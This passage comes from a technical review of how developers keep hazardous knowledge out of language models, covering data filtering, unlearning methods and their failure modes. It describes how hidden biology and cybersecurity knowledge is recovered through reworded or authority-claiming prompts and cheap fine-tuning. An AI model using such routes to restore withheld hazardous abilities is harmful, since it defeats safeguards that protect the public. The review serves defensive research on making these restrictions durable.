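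Ronchetti's experiments suggest that they often do. In the layers Ronchetti edited, harmless questions from dual-use fields needed on average only 8% of the dimensions to account for 95% of their activity. The method confines its changes to the remaining dimensions. If the columns of V are the main directions that harmless questions use, and ΔW is a change to a table of weights, the method applies

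ΔW(I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The bracket deletes whatever part of an input lies along V, so the change has no effect on that part. On one model with about 4 billion weights, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. On another model of similar size it fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. So developers can partly separate the two uses in small models, but the result depends heavily on the model.

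Most removal methods damage knowledge close to the target more than knowledge further away. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods that targeted hazardous biology, using about 353,000 questions on topics at increasing distances from the target. All eight made the model worse at nearby topics, and with nearly all of the methods the loss shrank with distance. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety test covering six sciences, reports a similar result for two other models. Unlearning made them slightly safer, mostly because they had become worse at biology.

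Rinberg and colleagues distinguish two causes of this damage. Some of it is incidental, because two topics often appear together in the training text and a method suppresses both even when neither depends on the other. Better methods could avoid that. The rest is unavoidable. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model can rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless pieces, so removing the ability completely would require removing the pieces too.

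In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested whether unlearning the harmful uses of a concept also damages a model's knowledge of its harmless uses. They taught models both kinds of use for 68 concepts, such as encryption and chemical synthesis, then applied unlearning with the harmful examples as the forget set (what the model should lose) and the harmless ones as the retain set (what it should keep). Their separation score is the average helpfulness of answers to harmless questions minus the average harmfulness of answers to harmful ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of four unlearning methods scored 0.31, compared with 0.62 for a copy trained only on the harmless examples.

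That gap suggests much of the damage is avoidable. But the original Llama already gave few harmful answers, so part of the copy's score may come from earlier refusal training. Kale and Harris also left out the most serious subjects, such as bioterrorism, so their result may not extend to vaccines and pathogens.

Hazardous knowledge may also be worth keeping, because a model may need it to recognise dangerous questions. Lee and colleagues taught a model to refuse hazardous questions and also to answer them after a special marker, which the public service never adds. This model wrongly refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while one with standard refusal training refused 97. They then varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, though the correlation was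 moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). The method helps only a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, because anyone who has the weights can add the marker.

How much the overlap matters depends on the deployment. The pharmacy loses little if laboratory virology is removed from its model, even if some harmless virology goes with it. A vaccine developer needs the same skills that make the model dangerous, so no list of what to keep can allow the safe use and rule out the dangerous one. For such cases, Dearnaley suggests either using a model that can be trusted to judge the ethics of its work, or carefully authorising, logging and monitoring access to one that can't.

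## Absent or merely suppressed knowledge, and training on filtered data

Suppose the pharmacy asks a contractor for an assistant that can't write exploits, and the model it receives fails every question on the subject. The skill may be gone, or the model may have only stopped showing it. In practice, the two cases differ in how hard the skill is to recover. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, so someone can recover it easily, perhaps with an unusual prompt or a few minutes of fine-tuning. If the knowledge has been removed, the model has to learn it again from material that contains it.

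Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine a world where it was 1949 and the training text said so. If an unlearning method really removes this fact, the weights it produces should be the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. Write θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer. Then removal means

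I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can retrain a large model in a world with different facts, so researchers estimate what is left by trying to get it out. They call any such effort elicitation.

### What the tester is able to do

A customer on the pharmacy's website can only type prompts, but can try many times and write long ones. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) put 16 solved questions in the prompt before the test question.

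Other people can also supply documents by pasting in a research paper or letting an agent search the web. A correct answer then shows only that the model can read and apply those documents.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, whether the developer published the weights, as with an open-weight model, or a thief stole them. Fine-tuning is a useful test even for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a wide range of fine-tuning attacks can't bring out an ability, that is strong evidence that the model lacks it, and the company then has less to fear from an unforeseen prompt.

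### Why a test score can't settle the matter

A low benchmark score shows only that the model didn't produce the answers when asked in that way. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information just by changing the question format. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can also fail to find knowledge that a jailbreak brings out.

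A model can also score well without having the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, while random guessing scores 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Even so, when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology papers to make them still more ignorant, the scores often went up. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

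### Training on some facts and testing on others

A relearning test fine-tunes a restricted model on a small amount of relevant data and measures how quickly the withheld ability returns. The result is hard to interpret because a model that answers virology questions after being fine-tuned on virology papers may have recovered suppressed knowledge or learned the answers from those papers.

Deeb and Roger solve this by splitting the facts at random into two groups, T and V. They apply unlearning to both, fine-tune the model on T, and test it on V. The facts are independent, so learning the year of one event doesn't help the model work out the year of another. If training on T restores the answers to V, those answers must have been in the weights already.

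They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (parameters are another name for weights) and four sets of facts. These were the years of major 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and invented birthdays that they had first taught the model. T contained 628 facts and V contained 157. They report

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

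If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 63%, the recovery rate would be 90%. Even complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 36%, because a model with none of the knowledge would still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing.

For knowledge from pretraining, all three unlearning methods tested had recovery rates of at least 88%, at settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. The methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removing it. The results also suggest that tests using freshly taught facts, such as the birthdays, can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

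This design works only for facts that are independent of each other. Someone who practises writing ten exploits gets better at writing the eleventh, so training a model on half of a skill also teaches it the other half. Deeb and Roger left skill-based questions out of their version of WMDP for this reason. For skills, a tester can measure how long a model takes to relearn one, but needs to compare that with how long a model that never had the skill would take to learn it. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow down fine-tuning, which can make suppressed knowledge look absent.

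### The compute ratio

Loss can be measured on any text about a subject, without writing questions, but it is hard to interpret. It drops quickly at the start of training and then more and more slowly, so a small difference late on can represent a great deal of learning. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, convert loss into an amount of training. They train an unrestricted baseline model, record its loss on the subject as it trains, and fit a curve L(s) giving the loss at step s. The inverse, L⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline had a particular loss. For a restricted model,

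compute ratio = L⁻¹(restricted model's loss) / L⁻¹(baseline's final loss).

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and the restricted model's loss on virology papers equals the baseline's loss at step 6,000. The compute ratio is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.60. By this measure, the restricted model is as good at virology as the baseline was 60% of the way through training. The difference in loss can still be small. If loss fell in proportion to s^(−0.1), where s is the number of training steps, a ratio of 0.60 would mean a loss only 5% above the baseline's final loss, and a ratio of 0.10 would mean a loss 26% above it.

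An ideal restricted model would have a ratio of 0 on withheld subjects and at least 1 on everything else, but even a model that knows nothing about a subject doesn't reach 0 on it. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, leaving out certain topics, including deadlines. One of these models still had a ratio of 0.65 on deadline stories, presumably because they use the same English and much of the same plotting as the other stories. A ratio of 0.65 would therefore be poor for some subjects and the best possible for others, and the only way to tell is to compare it with a model trained without the material.

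To check for suppression, Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on 512 passages from the withheld subject, about half a million tokens, and calculate the ratio again. A large jump suggests that the knowledge was suppressed. This amount of fine-tuning represents an attacker with limited resources. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover some of the competence from any model.

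Loss is an average over every word, including the grammar and house style of scientific papers, while a dangerous detail may take up one line. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the method, acknowledges that these evaluations measure next-token prediction and don't show how well a model performs real tasks. A model could predict the wording of virology papers poorly and still give useful advice on a failed experiment.

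### How a filter chooses what to leave out

Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of the training data. A filtered model is the natural baseline for other methods, because any ability it has in the withheld subject comes from the rest of its training or from material the filter missed.

O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI (a nonprofit AI laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, filtered whole documents. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as related to biological threats. A program then searched the training documents for these terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went into the training data. The team could either discard the rest or pass them to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to select which to keep. Even with the classifier, filtering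 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested six classifiers at Anthropic for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model following written instructions, did best on their test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that did almost as well. Surprisingly, when they added the large model as a second step, models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues think this may be because a language model had written their test documents, which differed from the real ones.

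A whole document is often too large a unit to filter, because a news report about a war may contain one paragraph on a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

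They tried two ways of withholding the flagged tokens: loss masking, where the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them, and removal, where a placeholder replaces them. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical words it reads. Removal prevents this but interrupts the sentences. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced performance on biology less than document filtering did, for the same reduction in performance on medicine.

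### How much the filters took away

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strict filter discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. Their lighter filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier for the final 50 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues don't give the size of their models. The last column below shows how much of the baseline's margin over random guessing (25%) remained after filtering.

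| Study and filter | Test | Unfiltered → filtered | Margin over guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict | WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0% → 35.4% | 58% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% → 24.4% | none |
| O'Brien and colleagues, lighter | WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0% → 34.0% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, lighter | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% → 26.8% | 16% |
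| Chen and colleagues | WMDP | 33.7% → 30.8% | 67% |

EleutherAI's summary of the study for general readers, *Deep Ignorance*, describes the filtered models as performing close to random chance. That is true when the models rate each answer separately, but when the prompt lists the options, they keep at least half of the unfiltered models' margin over chance. Some of that margin may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, and some from ordinary biology that the filter rightly kept.

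Chen and colleagues correctly report a 33% reduction, which is 2.9 of the 8.7 percentage points by which their baseline beat guessing. A baseline only 8.7 points above guessing left little to remove. Their filter also targeted weapons and kept related chemistry and biology.

Rathi and Radford removed a whole subject and got a much larger effect. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams after either kind of filtering, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. They also report a compute slowdown, which is the inverse of the compute ratio. With token removal it was more than 7,000-fold, meaning that unfiltered training would reach the same loss on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering it was about 30-fold. These figures probably overstate how much usable knowledge the models lacked,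 because token filtering directly impairs the prediction of medical words, which is what the loss measures. But token filtering also cut the correctness of free-form answers to health questions by a factor of ten or more, while document filtering had a milder effect.

Filtering can also work on models that don't handle human language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences by filling in hidden parts. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the proteins, some without any viral proteins, and some without a narrower set of viral proteins.

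Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size but changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008. The damage grew with scale. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for predicting viral mutations (a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect) rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, both versions gained about 0.23. Roland and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, found the same trend with scale in language models.

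But this average combines very different results for different virus families. At 3 billion parameters, filtering cut the mutation score by 0.342 for the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models predicted retrovirus sequences better than those of any other family. Filtering can't remove a skill that the model wouldn't have learned from the unfiltered data, so a test of filtering is of little use unless the unfiltered model is good at the subject.

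### Putting the withheld material in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the kind of biology papers they had filtered out. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but left the models able to read about them and reason from what they read.

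They also tested circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even when given the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood a tester who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

For an open-weight model, this is a serious gap wherever the material is easy to find. It matters less when the documents are scarce.

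### The price of fine-tuning the knowledge back in

To test the weights themselves, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology papers behind WMDP. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered baseline. A model with circuit breaking returned to the baseline after only a small amount of the same training.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with general text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the Wikipedia text taught the filtered models no relevant biology, it can't have taught the other model any either, so circuit breaking had only suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights. This is probably the clearest demonstration in these studies of the difference between suppressed and absent knowledge.

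Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They measured how many tokens of fine-tuning each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered one on medical text. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as models treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method. Those trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. So resistance to fine-tuning depends a good deal on the filtering method, and filtering doesn't guarantee much more resistance than unlearning.

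Maiwald and colleagues found that their filtered protein models of every size could recover completely or almost completely. The largest model was the most expensive to restore. Matching the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre AI chip, and they put the cost at $47 to $79. The 650-million-parameter model recovered on proteins from human-infecting viruses with less than a sixth of the compute needed for the slowest group. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly reports that fine-tuning can rapidly recover excluded knowledge in some biological models.

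The two teams' measurements are compatible, although O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant and Maiwald and colleagues call it not durable. The language-model test used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of what the model had trained on. The largest protein model needed between 0.25% and 0.4% of its original training compute to recover, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is a larger share than the language-model test covered. The teams also judge filtering's resistance by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with methods that fail after a few hundred steps or fewer, while Maiwald and colleagues ask whether an attacker could afford to undo it, and estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50.

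That price excludes the cost of the data. Most viral protein sequences are public, but the papers in the language-model test came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including writing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect. If they are right, the scarcity of good data protects a filtered language model more than the cost of computing does. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

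An attacker may not always need the withheld data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. Filtering is likely to be harder to undo for facts than for skills, because skill at predicting mutations carries over from one protein to another, while a specific fact about a virus doesn't follow from general Wikipedia text.

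It's unclear how durability changes as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller one. This may be because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount of data. The dollar cost of recovery rose with the size of the protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be noise.

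### What filtering costs the developer

Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford added even a few random errors to the labels, and their best classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate by flagging even slightly suspicious text, which removes nearly all of the unwanted text but also much harmless text. Larger models were less affected by that loss, but it still made them generally worse. Good labels also came from models far more capable than the ones being trained, and a company training its most capable model has no stronger one to do the labelling.

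The models lost little useful knowledge in these experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter lowered the overall MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, and the lighter one barely changed it. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Chen and colleagues found that harmless chemistry and biology suffered most when they filtered aggressively. But tests like MMLU cover textbook knowledge, and none of the three language-model studies measured what a working vaccine researcher would lose.

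Like the unlearned model that Lee and colleagues tested, a filtered model may answer questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. One of Rathi and Radford's models told a user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. But they also found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject missing from its training. After the same training to refuse health questions, models trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling one withheld branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for each.

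Filtering seems to work poorly for tendencies, such as being rude or trying to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained with harmful and toxic text filtered out. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that a model can learn these tendencies from almost any data because they require no precise knowledge.

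Outsiders can't easily check how well companies filter. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), says the company filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data. EleutherAI complained at the time that no company reporting such filtering had explained how it filtered, how much it removed or what effect that had.

The largest drawback for least privilege is that every scope needs its own training run. Roland and colleagues counted five runs for five scopes. An operator who wanted to switch four subjects on or off independently would need 2⁴ = 16 models. A developer could save money by training one heavily filtered model and then teaching copies of it the subjects that particular customers may use. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient. The protein study supports them, since a developer could add a competence for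 the same $80 that an attacker would spend to restore it. The developer would still have to store and run a separate model for each scope.

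## Unlearning after training

A developer has to filter data before training, which is no help when a finished model turns out to know too much. Unlearning starts from the finished weights. The developer collects a forget set and a retain set, and then trains the model a little further on both. Most methods minimise a sum of two terms,

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ),

where θ is the weights and λ controls how strongly training protects everything else. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

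Suppose the pharmacy wants its model to lose virology. One forget example is "The virus that causes smallpox is called variola", and one retain example is "Taking aspirin with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding". Before unlearning, the model gives "variola" a probability of 0.8 and "bleeding" 0.9. (Nobody needs to hide the name of the smallpox virus, but it makes a short example, and the numbers are invented.)

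### Pushing the answer down

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Its forget term is

L_forget = log π_θ(x),

where π_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives the text x, so minimising it makes the text less likely. A model scores every possible next word and then converts the scores into probabilities. Each step of gradient ascent lowers the score of "variola" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. The push is therefore weak at first and strongest after the method has already worked. It also never stops, because log p can fall forever.

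The same weights help produce "bleeding", so its probability might also drop, from 0.9 to 0.7. The retain term raises it again by training the model on that sentence in the normal direction. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call this combination GradDiff, for gradient difference.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push fade. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its forget term as

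L_forget = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)]),

where π_ref is the original model's probability, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. The gradient of this expression is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by

2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

The multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less likely than it was in the original model. With β = 1, the two methods push on "variola" as follows:

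| Probability of "variola" | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.0025 |

A smaller β makes the push fade more slowly. NPO usually damages "bleeding" less, because its push on the weights that both sentences share weakens during training.

### Scrambling the internal state

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the final answer and acts on the list of numbers h inside a chosen layer:

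L_forget = ‖h − c·u‖², L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖².

Here u is a random direction, c sets how far along u the target lies, and h₀ is the original model's state for the same text.

In a simplified example, h has only two numbers. On the smallpox sentence it is (3, 1), and the random target is (−4, 5), so the forget term starts at 49 + 16 = 65. Training moves the state towards the target, and the later layers then receive numbers unrelated to smallpox. On the warfarin sentence the state is (2, −1). If the update shifts it to (1, 0), the retain term rises from 0 to 2 and training pushes the state back.

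### Flattening the prediction

Entropy maximisation, or MaxEnt, trains the model to be as unsure as possible about the forget text. One way to write its forget term is

L_forget = log V − H(p), with H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where V is the number of words the model can choose from and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With four possible words at 0.8, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, the term is about 0.68. It reaches zero when each word has a probability of 0.25, and then the push stops. With a real vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, "variola" would end up at 0.001%. The retain term is the ordinary training loss on "bleeding".

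Lee, Foote and colleagues compared unlearning methods by removing multiplication and division from a small model while trying to keep addition and subtraction. After MaxEnt, the model got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. After RMU, it got 62% and 6.8%.

These objectives specify only how the model should behave, or what its internal state should be, when training ends. None of them contains a term for what happens if someone trains the model again.

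### What prompts alone bring back

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, recovered facts from unlearned models without fine-tuning them. Microsoft Research publicised the study on November 30, 2026, in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026). The next day, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported the study's success rate as "in up to 84.3% of tests".

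Gupta and colleagues used TOFU, a test built on 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on the full set, then separately used NPO, two related methods and RMU to make it unlearn two of the authors. By the standard statistical measure, the models unlearned with NPO and the two related methods behaved much like a model that had never seen those authors, while the RMU model matched it less closely. A second language model then wrote eight kinds of prompt for each of the 40 questions about the two authors, and rewrote the prompts that failed.

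RMU's 84.3% is an average over the eight kinds of prompt, or about 270 of 320 responses. The model with no unlearning scored 87.5%. NPO lowered the success rate most, to 72.8%, so the reductions from unlearning ranged from about 3 to 15 percentage points.

The 84.3% figure probably overstates how many facts came back. A response counted as a leak if an automatic judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a person checked ten responses, they agreed with the judge on seven, and two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. Some right answers were also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the model says that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Giving the same prompts to a model that was never trained on the authors would show how much of the score comes from guessing. But the judge scored the original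 model in the same way, so the small gap between the original and the unlearned models is still evidence that unlearning worked poorly.

The question's wording mattered a good deal. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded 45% to 70% of the time, and prompts that claimed some authority succeeded 82.5% to 90% of the time. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recover a forgotten fact more easily than direct questions do. So a tester who asks only direct questions will miss much of what the model still knows.

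### Why a little fine-tuning undoes it

By the end of 2024, researchers knew that fine-tuning reverses unlearning. Deeb and Roger had recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on facts learned in pretraining by fine-tuning on other facts. In another early experiment, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

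Lee, Foote and colleagues showed that training a model to imitate ignorance more closely doesn't stop it from quickly relearning what it was meant to forget. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Even so, over 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers, explains that the structure behind the ability stayed in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect it.

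Four studies from 2026 look at how that reconnection happens.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) tested which kinds of harmless text bring back facts a model has unlearned. Earlier work suggested that text on the same topic was more effective, but that work had used more training steps for the on-topic text. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as on-topic text.

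They then made a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters forget ten TOFU authors, and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a date and place of birth. One fine-tuning set had other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other had questions about the full names of different authors, in the same sentence pattern as the test. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the second set restored the forgotten names within a few updates, although none of those names appeared in it. Fine-tuning on the first set, which did contain the names, recovered nothing.

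This suggests that unlearning had mostly taught the model not to answer questions with that sentence pattern, and that training on similar questions reversed the effect. Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence patterns before unlearning. In their tests, this made the forgotten names harder to restore and caused less damage to other knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues looked at internal states instead. Across many texts, a model's state varies a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. They found that unlearning mainly shifts the state along the few large directions, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of that shift. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

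share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·T is 3 for a large direction, fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change. A direction with a hundredth of the variance recovers by only 3% in the same number of steps. Unlearning thus makes most of its changes where they are cheapest to undo.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, build on a claim from another team, Yang and colleagues, that unlearning creates "spurious suppressors". On this account, training leaves the weights that produce the unwanted answer in place and recruits previously inactive weights to cancel their effect. Fine-tuning then needs only to disturb the cancelling weights. To find them, Li, Li and colleagues estimate each weight's contribution to an answer y as

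A = θ · ∂log p(y)/∂θ.

A positive value means the weight supports the answer. A weight with a zero or negative value could become a suppressor if unlearning changes it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they examined public models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods hide this knowledge. The figures come from a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the models scored close to guessing on multiple-choice questions when they had to choose a letter from A to D. When the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the written answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most questions they had been able to answer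 before unlearning.

With gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. In some of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some answers back. These neurons had been active on all kinds of text before unlearning, which amplified their activity 3 to 50 times, and more than that in one method. So this study supports the idea of suppression, but not the part of Yang and colleagues' claim about inactive weights. The methods that looked best on the usual test instead behaved like a hidden trigger, disrupting the model's calculations whenever it read about cybersecurity.

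### Changing what the update touches

Several fixes are meant to keep unlearning away from the parts that fine-tuning can easily restore. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, find the directions that many kinds of text share and remove them before calculating each update. Xiao and colleagues remove the large directions from the forget term, so that it acts only on the small ones. Li, Li and colleagues shrink updates to potential suppressors and to weights that matter for general knowledge.

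The table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested on the rest, while Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on a random 20% of the forget set. The unlearning method "MLP Breaking" pushes the output of each MLP block away from its original direction.

| Method | Model | Fine-tuning data | After unlearning → after fine-tuning |
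|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80% | 28.7% → 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and small directions | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Gradient ascent | Llama 3, 8 billion | 20% | 35.4% → 59.6% |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 20% | 37.4% → 45.1% |
| CIR | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 20% | 31.3% → 31.5% |
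| Limits on suppressors | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 20% | 29.8% → 31.0% |

The original Llama 3.1 scored 57.6%, so fine-tuning after RMU restored nearly all of what RMU had removed. After the best combination, fine-tuning restored only about a fifth of the original margin over guessing. This combination also did less damage elsewhere, lowering the MMLU score from 65.1% to 64.7%, whereas RMU lowered it to 52.8%.

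The evidence for targeting suppressors is weaker, because CIR has no such limits and did about as well on the 3-billion-parameter model. CIR also looks nearly perfect after the smaller amount of fine-tuning and much less so after the larger amount. The models and forget terms differ too, but a method that holds up after some fine-tuning may well fail after more.

A small recovery can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to unlearned versions of four models. Versions that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Three versions of Llama 3.1 that unlearning had severely damaged also recovered little, at most 1.2 percentage points. The best combination in the table had neither problem, since it forgot the facts and kept its general knowledge.

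Sharpness-aware methods take another approach, which is to look for weights where unlearning survives small disturbances. They minimise the worst case nearby,

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + ε),

together with a retain term, where ε is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Fine-tuning can move the weights further than ρ, and then the method promises nothing. Xiao and colleagues found that on the 8-billion-parameter Llama it still acts mainly along the large, easily restored directions. Lee, Foote and colleagues report that distillation resisted relearning substantially better.

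### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's outputs

Distillation avoids the leftover structure by discarding the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues first make a model unlearn a skill, then train a new model that starts from random weights to copy the first model's predictions. The new model can learn only what those predictions reveal, so it doesn't acquire abilities that remain hidden in the old one.

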